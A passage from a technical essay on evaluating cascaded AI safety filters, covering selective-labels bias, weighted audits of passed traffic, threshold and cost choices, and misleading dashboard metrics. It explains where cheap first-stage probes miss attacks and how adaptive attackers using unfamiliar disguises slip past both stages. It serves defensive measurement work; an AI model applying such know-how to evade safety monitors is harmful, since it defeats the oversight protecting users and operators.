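*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) examines this problem in evaluating algorithms that predict whether a defendant will commit a crime if released on bail. A court learns the answer only for defendants the judge released. If an algorithm would have released someone the judge jailed, nobody can check whether that would have been a mistake.

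Their solution, which they call contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. A lenient judge releases more people, so the court has outcomes for more of that judge's defendants. From this released group, the researchers remove the people the algorithm rates as most dangerous, as if it had jailed them, until the share jailed matches a stricter judge's. They then compare how many of the people still free went on to offend under the algorithm and under the stricter judge. This comparison isn't possible for a first stage with one fixed threshold, because all its decisions are made at the same level of leniency.

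*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting heart disease, describes verification bias as closely related to selective labels. It cites 2023 work by Corbin and colleagues that found that testing a medical model only on patients with known outcomes can substantially misstate how well it will perform on all patients.

Selective labels can also lead an operator to reject an improvement. The core difficulty, according to D'Amour (2025) in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, is that the data for evaluating a new system come from the system it is meant to improve. Suppose the operator in the running example considers a new first stage that would escalate 890 of the 900 harmful exchanges that the old one escalates and 60 of the 100 that the old one passes. The new filter's recall is 95%, compared with 90% for the old one. But the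 operator has labels only for the 900, on which the old filter scores 100% and the new one scores 98.9%. No replacement can score higher than the old filter on exchanges that the old filter selected.

### Weighting each label by its chance of existing

The correction is to give each labelled item a weight of one divided by its chance of being labelled. If reviewers label a random 1% of passed traffic, each passed exchange they read stands for 100 passed exchanges. Every escalated exchange gets a label, so each one stands only for itself. The estimate is

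first-stage recall ≈ (total weight of labelled harmful items that were escalated) ÷ (total weight of all labelled harmful items).

In the running example, a random 1% of passed traffic is 95,000 exchanges. The passed traffic contains 100 leaks, so reviewers should find about one in that sample.

| Method | Harmful items escalated | Leaks counted | First-stage recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use labels from escalated items only | 900 | 0 | 900/900, or 100% |
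| Add the audit labels without weights | 900 | 1 | 900/901, or 99.9% |
| Add the audit labels with weights | 900 | 100 | 900/1,000, or 90% |

The middle row shows the easiest mistake to make, because the operator has already done the laborious part, reading 95,000 passed exchanges. Pooling the labels treats both groups as if reviewers had checked them at the same rate, but they checked every escalated exchange and only one in 100 of the rest.

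Begg and Greenes use Bayes' rule to reach the same answer. They estimate how common harm is in each group and multiply by the size of the group. Escalated exchanges are 5% of all traffic and 0.18% of them are harmful, which makes 9 harmful escalated exchanges per 100,000 exchanges overall. The other 95% of traffic contains one leak per 95,000 exchanges, or 1 per 100,000 overall. Recall is therefore 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. Arifin and Yusof (2025) applied both methods to a breast cancer test in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, and each lowered the test's estimated recall from 78.8% to 29.2%. Only 88 of the study's 900 patients had had a biopsy.

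Weighting removes the systematic error, but it also counts each leak the reviewers find as 100, so the estimate depends heavily on chance. It is exactly 90% only if they find exactly one leak, which would happen in about 37% of audits. They would find none in another 37% or so, giving an estimate of 100%, and two in about 18%, giving 82%.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, show that a single missed case can sharply lower a test's corrected recall. In their hypothetical screening programme, doctors biopsy 40 of 400 patients with normal scans. If none of the 40 has cancer, the scan's corrected recall is 100%, and if one does, it is 87%. They found the same problem in a published study of a cervical cancer test with 435 participants. The study reported a corrected recall of 100% without a confidence interval,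 but one missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%.

The recall estimate was much steadier in a heart-scan study with 32 known misses. Cronin and Vickers calculated that recall would rise only from 65% to 68% if there had been 25 misses, and fall only to 62% if there had been 40. The number of misses found affects the estimate's stability more than the number of items checked, so an operator whose filter rarely misses harms needs an audit sample that is large or aimed at likely misses.

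### When the correction works

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions under which data of this kind yield a single answer instead of a range. The first is overlap, which means every item has some chance of being labeled. The second is that labels are missing at random, which here means that among items with the same recorded features, harmful ones are as likely to be labeled as harmless ones.

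A plain cascade violates overlap, the requirement that every exchange have some chance of being labeled, because an exchange below the threshold has zero chance. Corrections that divide by that chance can't be used for these exchanges, even when we know exactly how the filter made its decisions. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard adjustments often fail on selective labels even when no unrecorded factor influenced the decisions.

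An audit that leaves out some traffic can also violate overlap. Suppose the operator has promised certain business customers that no person will read their conversations, and 40 of the 100 leaks are in those conversations. A 1% sample of everything else would give a weighted count of 60 leaks on average, so first-stage recall would appear to be about 94%. The operator can honestly report recall only for the traffic it audited.

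The missing-at-random condition fails when people choose what to label for reasons they don't record. Imagine that staff read 95,000 passed exchanges that struck them as suspicious and found 20 leaks. If the operator treated those exchanges as a random 1%, it would estimate 2,000 leaks, twenty times the true number. The estimate can also be too low, for example if reviewers skip long conversations and attackers hide their requests in them. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) states the general rule that analysts can adjust for recorded factors but not for unobserved ones.

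A safety team is better placed here than a doctor or a judge. A judge sees how a defendant behaves in court, and a doctor notices that a patient looks ill, but these impressions may not be recorded in the data. A computer can draw passed exchanges at random and save the probability it used for each one. The probabilities needn't be equal, as long as they are all above zero and the operator keeps them. A random draw meets both conditions by design, provided that reviewers label everything drawn.

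### Retraining on the second stage's verdicts

Second-stage verdicts are a convenient source of training data for the first stage because the operator already has hundreds of thousands a day. But they cover only exchanges that the first stage found suspicious, so a first stage retrained only on these verdicts never learns from the harmful exchanges it missed.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes this loop mathematically. In each round, a decision-maker deploys a model that scores every case, then observes the true outcome only for cases that score at or above a threshold. The paper gives loans as one example, since a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. If the decision-maker trains the next model only on the observed outcomes, the current model determines which cases the next one can learn from.

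The operator also has to decide how to use the passed traffic in training. If it is left out, the leaks contribute nothing. Labeling it all harmless supplies plenty of ordinary conversations but is worse for the leaks, because all 100 are mislabeled and training pushes their scores down. Those 100 wrong labels are a small fraction of the 9,500,000, but they cover a tenth of all the harmful exchanges in the example, including whatever disguises currently work.

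Recall can then drift downwards while every internal test looks fine. Suppose the operator retrains the first stage once a month and checks that each new version still escalates 99% of the harmful exchanges that the previous one would have escalated. Suppose also that the traffic mix stays the same and no new version catches anything the previous one missed. After 12 rounds, the check has shown 99% every time, but first-stage recall has fallen from 90% to about 80% and leaks have risen from 100 to about 202 a day.

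This example is pessimistic, because a retrained model will often catch some old leaks that resemble harms it has seen. Whether that outweighs the losses depends on how different the leaks are from those harms. The model will probably catch spelling variations on a familiar request, but it may still miss requests disguised in a new way.

Evidence from real decisions supports part of the argument. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, used the nearly random assignment of bail judges in New York City to correct for the missing outcomes of jailed defendants, and their corrected algorithms predicted more accurately. This is good evidence that selective labels make a model worse and that correcting for them helps. It is weaker evidence about the loop, because they corrected one dataset once and didn't follow a model through repeated retraining.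 The performative prediction model is theory, and the bail results don't show how quickly recall would fall in content moderation, fraud detection or lending, so an operator would have to measure the decline on its own passed traffic.

### Dashboard figures that mislead

Operators watch daily counts of flags and refusals. A sudden fall in these counts can have different causes, even though it looks like good news. The second and third columns below start from the running example and show two causes that produce the same fall.

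| Per day | Before | Harmful use halves | A new disguise spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Harmful exchanges escalated | 900 | 450 | 450 |
| Flags correctly upheld | 855 | about 428 | about 428 |
| Second-stage recall on escalated harmful items | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Leaks | 100 | 50 | 550 |

The operator can't see the leaks, so its records are the same in both cases. Second-stage recall stays at 95%, so a team could accurately report that figure every week while the number of leaks rose more than fivefold.

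Better precision can mislead in the same way. If the operator raises the first-stage threshold so that escalations fall from 500,000 to 100,000 a day, and the harmful exchanges among them fall from 900 to 700, the first stage's precision nearly quadruples, from 0.18% to 0.7%. Reviewers waste less time and the system costs less to run, but the number of harmful exchanges that the first stage misses triples, from 100 to 300 a day.

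Complaints and user reports are also unreliable signs of progress. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) argue that a fall in confirmed reports is never by itself a sign of improvement. Confirmed reports can establish a minimum number of items that a platform missed, but the count also falls when people stop reporting. In a chat service, the user who obtained forbidden help is often the only person who knows the filter failed, and has no reason to report it.

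According to the same paper, a company can make its accuracy figure look better by granting fewer appeals. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish indicators of their automated systems' accuracy but doesn't define "accuracy", so a platform may use the share of its removals that nobody successfully appealed. Each valid appeal the platform turns down inflates that share. The share also excludes harmful items left up, which Agarwal and colleagues say a platform must find before it can measure recall.

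A dashboard may also report the number of known misses, which will usually be zero in a cascade with no audit. Agarwal and colleagues recommend that platforms report a check that could not have found a problem as "uninformative" instead of counting it as a pass. The accurate entry for the 9,500,000 exchanges that nobody read is "not examined".

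## Setting the first stage: threshold, cost and combined scores

Anyone setting up a cascade has to choose a first-stage threshold, work out its cost, and decide how to combine the two stages' scores. Of these, the choice of threshold affects leaks the most.

### Choosing the threshold by recall

Developers often set a classifier's threshold by how many harmless requests it would refuse. Cunningham and colleagues did this for the second stage of their earlier cascade, choosing a threshold at which it would flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations if it ran alone. A limit on refusals makes sense there because a second-stage flag leads to a refusal, whereas a first-stage flag on a harmless exchange leads only to an extra check. Holding the first stage to the same 0.1% would let through harmful exchanges that the operator had the capacity to escalate. The researchers instead set the first-stage threshold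 by recall on red-team examples.

To set the threshold, the operator collects harmful examples that the first stage didn't see in training, scores them, and picks the highest threshold that still escalates the target share of them. The operator then runs the first stage on live traffic at that threshold to measure the escalation rate. If escalating that much traffic is too expensive, the operator needs a better first stage or a bigger budget. Raising the threshold also saves money, but more harmful traffic then skips the second stage.

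With 200 examples and a target of 95%, the obvious choice is a threshold that misses ten. But that threshold fits these particular 200 examples, and the next 200 will score a little differently. *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (2025), which covers database searches that use a cheap model to avoid running an expensive one, warns that a cutoff chosen on a validation set guarantees nothing about recall. Even if the 200 are a random sample of all harmful traffic, a threshold that misses exactly ten of them has about a 58% chance of catching less than 95% of harmful traffic overall. To bring that chance below 5%, the operator can allow only four misses, which means aiming for 98% on the examples. With fewer than 59 examples, even missing none of them is not enough. (These figures come from the binomial distribution.)

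*Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies* (2020) applies this caution to database searches. The user sets a target recall and an acceptable probability of missing it, and the method picks a threshold using a sample of the records to be searched, labelled by the expensive model. A safety team usually gets its harmful examples from red-teamers and past cases, so a similar calculation would account for sampling error but not for differences between those examples and live attacks.

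The same paper recommends setting a new threshold for each search, partly because production models drift. Drift is a particular problem for probes because they read the activations of the model they guard. When the operator updates that model, the old threshold may no longer give the same recall.

Kramár and colleagues instead set the thresholds of their Gemini probes to minimise their weighted error rate. This rate counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, so it improves if a threshold misses another 9% of one set of attacks but avoids false alarms on another 1% of one set of ordinary traffic. That trade-off may be reasonable for a classifier whose flags lead directly to refusals, but not for a first stage that has to meet a recall target.

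### What the examples must contain

Kramár and colleagues tested a probe that averages its score over the whole prompt. It missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of attacks in very long prompts, where a small harmful part hardly changes the average. An operator who set this probe's threshold on short examples would expect to catch 86% of attacks but would catch fewer than 1% of the long ones. A more elaborate probe missed 10.0% of the short attacks and 87.9% of the long ones, but a version trained on long prompts missed only 1.3% of the long ones.

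The harmful examples therefore need to cover every kind of exchange the service accepts, including long documents, conversations over many turns, other languages and code, and the known ways of disguising harmful content. The operator should calculate recall separately for each kind, because a large group of easy examples can keep overall recall high even when the first stage misses almost all of a small group.

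Harmless examples need the same variety, or the cost estimate will be wrong. Another probe takes a running average of its score through the prompt and uses the highest value. It flagged 1.0% of short ordinary prompts but 13.6% of very long ones. An operator who measured the escalation rate only on short prompts would badly underestimate the cost for a service that handles long documents.

Some of the harmless examples should also resemble the harmful ones. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on models that read both images and text. In one test, each photograph appeared twice, once with a harmless request and once with a harmful one. A probe that saw a blank grey image instead of the photograph still reached an AUROC of 0.96, so it could tell harmful requests from harmless ones by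 their wording alone. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) Similarly, if all a team's harmful examples came from red-teamers and all its harmless ones from ordinary users, a filter could score well by recognising how red-teamers write.

Sometimes no threshold catches enough harmful items without escalating too many harmless ones. When Zhang and colleagues moved their probes from one benchmark to another, AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.67. If scores are no better than random, a threshold low enough to catch 95% of harmful items also escalates about 95% of harmless ones. The operator then has to retrain or replace the first stage.

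### What a threshold costs

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 study from Anthropic, price a cascade with a short formula:

cost per item = c1 + f × c2.

Here c1 is the cost of running the first stage on one item, c2 is the cost of running the second, and f is the escalation rate. The researchers measure f only on harmless traffic because they assume harmful traffic is negligible. In the running example, only 900 of the 500,000 escalated exchanges are harmful.

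The table sets c2 to 1, so running the second stage on everything would have a cost of 1 per item. It sets the probe's cost to zero, which is very nearly accurate.

| First stage | Escalation rate | First-stage cost | Second-stage cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model one third the cost of the second stage | 10% | 0.333 | 0.100 | 0.433 |
| The same | 20% | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.533 |
| Probe | 5.5% | about 0 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
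| Probe | 11% | about 0 | 0.110 | 0.110 |

When the first stage is a language model, it accounts for most of the total cost, so doubling the escalation rate adds only 23%. When the first stage is a probe, doubling the rate nearly doubles the total. The probe design still costs little, and an operator could escalate 43% of all traffic before paying as much as the language-model design costs at 10%. But the near-doubling could make an operator reluctant to lower the probe's threshold.

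The formula also helps explain why Anthropic's switch to a probe reduced compute eightfold, since the calculated compute falls from 0.433 to 0.055, a 7.9-fold reduction. Replacing the first stage while still escalating 10% of traffic would have reduced compute 4.3-fold. The rest of the calculated reduction comes from escalating only 5.5%. The lower rate may reflect a more accurate first stage, more leaks, or both.

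The first stage runs on every item, so its cost also applies to items that go on to the second. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested cheap filters that run on ordinary processors in front of a small language model that needs a graphics processor (GPU). It priced the cheap filter at $2.77 per million prompts and the language model at $6.80. For a test where 20.3% of prompts reached the language model, it reported a combined cost of $3.58. The combined cost should be $2.77 + 0.203 × $6.80, or $4.15. The lower figure results from charging escalated prompts only for the language model. With the correction, the cascade is about 1.6 times cheaper than running the language model on everything, not 1.9 times.

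The second stage's cost per item depends on how much it reads and writes. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) adds up a monitor's input and output tokens, which have different prices. A monitor that rereads the whole conversation after every new message reads 210 messages over a 20-message conversation and 820 over a 40-message one, compared with 20 and 40 if it reads each message once. Storing and reusing earlier computation avoids much of this cost, and Cunningham and colleagues relied on such caching to check replies as the model wrote them. An operator should calculate c2 from the items that the first stage escalates, which may be longer than average.

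Each further gain in recall tends to require more escalations than the last. In the running example, the first stage escalates about 556 exchanges for each harmful one it catches. Suppose that raising its recall from 90% to 95% would double escalations to 1,000,000 a day. The extra 500,000 checks would bring 50 more harmful exchanges to the second stage, or one for every 10,000 checks. The second stage would also see twice as much harmless traffic and would probably refuse more of it. To hold refusals steady, the operator would have to raise the second-stage threshold, which would undo some of the gain.

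### Four ways to join the stages

Once the operator has a threshold and a budget, they can use the scores in several ways. Only the last way listed in the table can catch harm that the original first stage scores below its threshold.

| Design | Below the first-stage threshold | After escalation | Effect on leaks at a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-stage veto | Passes | Second stage decides | None |
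| Averaged scores | Passes | A weighted average of both scores decides | None |
| Three-way verdict | Passes if below the lower threshold | Second stage decides unsure cases; the first stage refuses the highest-scoring ones | None |
| Several unlike first stages | Passes only if every first stage scores it low | Second stage decides | Can reduce them |

Averaging the two stages' scores uses information that the plain veto discards. Suppose the probe gives an escalated exchange a score of +2, the language model gives it −1, and the system refuses anything above zero. The language model alone would clear the exchange. With Anthropic's weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the language model, the combined score is 0.65, so the system refuses. In the running example, averaging could catch some of the 45 harmful exchanges that the second stage wrongly clears. It can also change correct verdicts,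 and it can't affect the 100 leaks.

The three-way verdict is the two-threshold design described earlier, and leaks depend on its lower threshold. Automatically refusing everything above the upper threshold saves second-stage work and stops the second stage from clearing content the first stage correctly flagged, but it also stops the second stage from correcting false alarms. The simplest version sets the two thresholds an equal distance either side of a single cutoff. Kramár and colleagues call this suboptimal and also tried choosing the thresholds separately. Separate thresholds suit a safety filter better, because the operator can reduce leaks by lowering one threshold without raising the other.

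Kramár and colleagues also found that escalating more items reduced overall error up to a point, then increased it, presumably because the language model was changing correct probe decisions to wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse in the cascade than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash at every level of cost, although the uncertainty in these results is large.

Adding another first stage gives a harmful item another chance to be escalated. OpenAI does this by letting any of several classifiers send content to its reasoning monitor. *HydroJEV* (2026) describes a similar rule in a system that looks for cyber-attacks and faults in water networks. If a fast screen labels an event harmless, a language model still reviews it unless a second screen also labels it harmless. The event also goes to review if the fast screen fails to return an answer, so a software fault can't count as a harmless result.

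Adding another first-stage screen also escalates more harmless traffic. If two screens each escalate 5% of traffic, together they escalate between 5% and 10%, depending on how much they overlap. A fair test compares the pair with a single screen whose threshold is lowered until it escalates the same total. The second screen is worth adding if the pair catches more harm than the single screen does, which is more likely when the two screens make different mistakes.

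### Anthropic's study of cheap monitors

In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared several candidates for a low-compute first stage. Each had to recognise prompts that sought help with biological weapons, without seeing the model's reply. They trained the candidates on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half harmful and half harmless. The harmful test prompts were about 4,000 dangerous questions rewritten in various ways, including ways absent from the training data, and 2,500 prompts that red-teamers had written to attack other models.

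An existing output classifier had flagged the reply to each of these 2,500 prompts as harmful. The test therefore left out any attack whose harmful reply the classifier failed to flag, which is the selective labels problem again, this time within a test set.

The candidates included linear probes, copies of the large model with only the last layer retrained, and smaller separate language models. A probe that kept a running average of its score did about as well as a separate model using 2% as much compute as the large one. Retraining only the last layer gave results close to those of a separate model using 25% as much. The retrained copies had looked much weaker on new examples from the same distribution as the training data, so an operator who compared candidates only on such examples might have rejected one of the best.

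The researchers then put each candidate in front of their strongest classifier and varied how much traffic the candidate escalated. With the running-average probe or the single retrained layer in front, they cut the cost more than tenfold without significantly reducing performance on the test. Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential, so the assumed costs are only illustrative, at 0.1% of the large model's cost for the probe and 4.25% for the layer. Under the cost formula, a tenfold saving lets the probe escalate up to 9.9% of harmless traffic and the layer up to 5.75%. The probe's limit depends much less on the assumed costs. If each cost were twice as high, the probe's limit would fall only to 9.8%, while the layer's would fall to 1.5%.

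Some of the cascades did slightly better than the strongest classifier alone. This is surprising, because the first stage can only reduce the set of items the second stage checks. The researchers think the two stages made different mistakes, so the first stage removed many more of the second stage's false alarms than of its correct flags.

An invented test with 1,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless prompts shows how this could work:

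1. Alone, the strong classifier flags 950 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones.
2. A first stage with a low threshold removes 50 of the 100 false alarms and only 5 of the 950 correct flags. The cascade now catches 945 harmful prompts with 50 false alarms.
3. The operator lowers the strong classifier's threshold until there are 100 false alarms again. If this catches 20 more harmful prompts, the total is 965.

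The cascade beats the strong classifier at the same false positive rate, 965 to 950, even though it can't catch anything the first stage passed. This is because the first stage removes enough false alarms for the second to use a lower threshold. If the first stage's threshold is high, the whole cascade can do worse than the first stage alone, because the second stage can only remove flags from an already short list. The researchers suggested averaging the scores or using a three-way verdict to improve on the simple veto, but didn't test either.

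### How differently the two stages fail

Cunningham and colleagues later tested averaging in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They combined pairs of classifiers, set each pair to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, and measured how many of their stored attacks succeeded. The probe and a small external language model did substantially better together than either did alone, while combining that language model with an even smaller one gave only a modest improvement.

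The researchers attribute this to the lower agreement, mentioned earlier, between the probe's scores and a language model's. They compared how the classifiers ranked the attacks from least to most suspicious, and concluded that a probe and an external classifier make more independent errors than two external classifiers do. This is plausible, because the probe reads the guarded model's internal activations while the external classifiers read the text. But agreement between rankings is indirect evidence, since two classifiers can rank a thousand attacks differently and still both miss the same ten. An operator deciding whether to add a checker should count the attacks that both classifiers miss at the thresholds it plans to use.

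The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same attacks they used to measure success, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. The exaggeration is probably small for the probe paired with the small language model, since equal weights worked almost as well. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the language models did. In a cascade, most of those flags would only lead to a second check, but with averaging, the probe's score also affects the decision to refuse.

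They also tested the pair as a cascade, with the probe deciding which exchanges the language model would see. The cascade stopped more attacks than the language model alone and used a hundredth of the compute. The language model accounts for nearly all the compute in such a cascade, so it must have run on only about 1% of the traffic used to calculate that figure.

Two checkers are more useful together when they make different mistakes. In a cascade, however, this also means that the second stage would have caught more of the harmful exchanges that the first stage fails to escalate. An operator who reads that a probe and a language model complement each other should therefore expect better verdicts on escalated exchanges, but should also worry more about the ones the probe passes.

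### When the first stage is sure and wrong

A three-way design relies on the first stage giving uncertain scores to the cases it gets wrong. Majhi and colleagues tested this with a three-stage pipeline: a list of suspicious text patterns, then a filter that scores prompts by the words they contain, and finally Mamba, a small language model. The word filter scores each prompt from 0 to 1, blocks it above 0.65, allows it below 0.35 and escalates anything in between.

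Only 1.9% of prompts from the same nine collections as the training data reached Mamba. Narrowing the margin to 0.05 changed F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, by about 0.001. The researchers therefore say that operators whose traffic resembles the training data can narrow the margin to save money.

The result was very different when they trained the word filter on four collections and tested it on the other five. Of 3,196 attacks, the pattern list and the word filter caught 889 and would have allowed the other 2,307. Mamba caught 397 of these. The pipeline missed the remaining 1,910, so its recall was 40%, although Mamba caught 97.5% of attacks when it checked every prompt. Majhi and colleagues write that none of the 2,307 attacks, 72% of the total, reached Mamba. But the 397 that Mamba caught must have reached it, so the share that never did is at most 60%.

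The word filter gives almost no weight to words it hasn't seen in training, so it can score an unfamiliar attack as clearly harmless. Widening the margin from 0.05 to 0.15 raised F1 from 0.478 to 0.573, but most of the missed attacks scored too low to fall within even the wider margin. An operator who had chosen the margin using familiar attacks would have had no reason to widen it.

The comparison probably makes Mamba look better than it is. The researchers used one version of it for every test and trained that version partly on disguised prompts made from a mixture of all nine collections, so its training data probably included prompts from the five collections that were new to the word filter. The test also had only 100 harmless prompts, too few to measure false alarms well. Neither problem changes the main finding about the first stage, which is that it allowed most of the unfamiliar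 attacks with high confidence.

A fixed margin can also send too many samples to the second stage. In a test of toxic language, where the word filter's best cutoff was 0.15 rather than near 0.5, the pipeline's 0.15 margin escalated 99.5% of samples. Operators should choose the lower threshold for each task based on recall on harmful examples, including examples from sources not used in training.

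### People who adapt

All these tests use fixed collections of attacks, but real attackers can choose what to send. Suppose a test set has 960 familiar attacks, of which the first stage catches 97%, and 40 that use an unusual disguise, of which it catches none. The first stage's average recall is about 93%, but recall would fall to zero if attackers learned of the disguise and all adopted it. Average recall on a fixed set therefore puts no lower limit on recall against attackers who look for the filter's weakest point, and the set may not include the kind of attack they find.

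A cascade makes that search easier in one respect, because an attacker who beats the first stage also avoids the second. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that even a small loss of quality in the first stage could give attackers a significant advantage if attacks on it are easier to find. They also warn that their cascade's gains on a fixed test set may not hold against attackers who adapt. Their test prompts came from red-teamers who had attacked other models and knew nothing of these detectors. The researchers add that probes might hold up worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because a probe sits inside the model under attack.

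Still, beating the first stage isn't necessarily easy. The later probe-based cascade did well against paid attackers who could adapt, and disguising a request can make the model's answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect on a set of hard science questions, where Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%. Under two attacks that had beaten the older classifiers, its score fell to 32.3% and 49%. So an attacker who gets past the filter may get worse help. But some disguises do less damage than others, as these scores show, and the researchers expect that attackers can probably find new ones that preserve more of the model's ability.

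An operator can prepare for this by having red-teamers attack the first stage directly and recording its score for every harmful exchange they produce, whether or not the second stage would have caught it. Each disguise that scores below the threshold then becomes a separate group in the example set, with recall measured for that group. If lowering the threshold enough to catch the group would escalate most of the traffic, the operator needs another first stage that recognises the disguise. Escalating a small random share of all traffic also gives every disguised exchange some chance of reaching the second stage, though at a rate of 1% that chance is only 1 in 100.

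## Sampling the passed traffic

To find out how many harmful exchanges the first stage lets through, someone has to examine exchanges it passed. Outsiders can do the same kind of check on the social network Bluesky, which publishes both its full stream of posts and the labels its moderation service attaches to them. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) checked 1,000 labelled posts and 1,000 posts drawn at random from the stream for harm. Of the labelled posts, 83.7% were harmful, but the service had labelled only 22.2% of the harmful posts in the random sample.

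The 22.2% recall estimate is rough because 1,000 random posts contain few harmful ones. If 5% were harmful, the estimate would rest on about 50 posts, and the true recall could be between 13% and 35%. Harm in the running example is 500 times rarer, so reviewers would have to read far more posts to get an equally precise estimate. We assume for now that every label is correct (reviewers' mistakes are a separate problem).

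### Running an audit

1. Define the population and the period, for example every exchange the first stage passed in June, in every language and product. This includes exchanges that the filter never scored because of a software fault. If a new model or threshold goes live on 15 June, each half of the month needs its own estimate.
2. Have a computer draw the sample by a chance rule, and save each item's chance of selection.
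3. Label everything drawn. Reviewers can't swap a long or confusing exchange for an easier one.
4. Weight each leak by one divided by its chance of selection, so that it also stands for the leaks nobody drew.
5. Calculate an interval for the number of leaks, then convert it into an interval for first-stage recall.

In a simple random sample every passed item has the same chance. If reviewers find k leaks in a sample of n items from N passed items, then

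estimated leaks = N × k/n

first-stage recall ≈ H ÷ (H + estimated leaks),

where H is the number of harmful items that the first stage escalated in the same period. If reviewers in the running example read 285,000 of a day's 9,500,000 passed exchanges and find three leaks, the estimate is 100 leaks and recall is 900/1,000, or 90%.

Three is a small count, though, and chance could easily have made it one or seven. The usual 95% range for a count of three is about 0.6 to 8.8. Scaled up, that range becomes 21 to 292 leaks, which puts first-stage recall between 76% and 98%.

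The usual margin of error, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, works badly for counts this small. With three leaks, its lower limit is below zero. Winkler, Smith and Fryback point out in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that the formula fails when the count is zero, because it gives a margin of zero. For the same reason, *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, reports recall and false positive rates with Wilson intervals, which stay reliable in small samples.

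Drawing whole conversations instead of single exchanges can make the estimate less precise, because leaks tend to come in runs. A sample with 30 leaks from 30 separate draws has a relative standard error (the typical size of the chance error, as a share of the estimate) of about 18%. If the 30 leaks came from six conversations with five leaks each, the figure would be about 41%, because the sample would contain only six independent finds. The operator can avoid this by drawing single exchanges and counting only the verdict on each exchange drawn. Reviewers can still be shown the surrounding conversation, which they often need to understand the exchange.

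### When the audit finds nothing

Many audits will find no leaks, and for these an upper bound on the leak rate is more useful than an estimate of zero. If the leak rate is p, a random sample of n items contains no leaks with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for p gives an upper 95% bound of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever a report gives a complication rate of zero, and recommended it for samples of more than 30.

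The table applies the rule to the running example.

| Passed exchanges read, with no leaks found | Upper bound on leaks a day | First-stage recall could be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28,500 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 2,850 | 24% |
| 100,000 | 285 | 76% |
| 285,000 | 100 | 90% |
| 570,000 | 50 | 95% |

A team that reads 10,000 passed exchanges and finds no leaks could still have a first stage that misses three quarters of the harm. To support a claim of 90% recall, the team would need to read about 285,000 exchanges and find no leaks. It can collect the labels over many days. At 10,000 a day, this would take just over four weeks, provided that nobody changes the filter in the meantime.

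A first stage with recall of exactly 90% leaks one item in 95,000, so a sample of 285,000 items would contain three leaks on average, and the audit would find none only about 5% of the time. For an 80% chance of finding none, the first stage would have to leak only about seven exchanges a day, which is a recall of 99.2%. An operator who believes recall is near 90% should therefore expect to find leaks and plan to count them. To show that recall is at least 85% when it is really 90%, reviewers would need to find about 13 leaks, which takes about 1.2 million labels.

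### Random escalation

The second stage already checks millions of exchanges a month, more than people can read, so the operator can also send it a random 1% of passed traffic, regardless of score, as a standing sample. In the running example, this adds 95,000 checks a day to the existing 500,000, a 19% increase in the second stage's workload. Over 30 days the sample contains 2,850,000 exchanges, about 30 of them leaks.

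The relative standard error of a count is about one divided by its square root, or about 18% for 30 leaks. Each sampled leak represents 100, so the estimate is 3,000 leaks over the month, or 100 a day, with a 95% range of about 67 to 143 a day. First-stage recall is then 90%, with a range of 86% to 93%.

Randomly escalating 1% of passed traffic provides very little protection. It catches one of the 100 leaks each day, which raises the cascade's recall by about a tenth of a percentage point. It is still a good way to measure leaks, because the accuracy of an estimate depends on the number of leaks in the sample and hardly at all on the share of all leaks it contains. Opinion polls can survey a thousand people to estimate the views of millions of voters for the same reason. Escalating 5% instead would catch five times as many leaks, but it would reduce the relative error only from 18% to 8%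 and nearly double the second stage's work.

A standing sample also reveals changes that don't show up in the ordinary records, such as the new disguise in the earlier example that raised leaks from 100 a day to 550. With 1% random escalation, the sample would contain about 16 leaks over three days instead of three. An alarm set at nine leaks in three days would go off by chance in about one three-day period in 260 and would catch this disguise about 98% of the time.

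The operator has to mark the randomly escalated exchanges in its records. Otherwise a leak found this way looks like an ordinary escalation and is counted as a first-stage catch, which puts calculated recall back at 100%. The operator also has to decide whether a second-stage flag on a sampled exchange should trigger a refusal. The choice doesn't change the estimate, but refusing stops a little harm and adds some false refusals, while only recording the verdict leaves users unaffected.

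### Reading more where leaks are likelier

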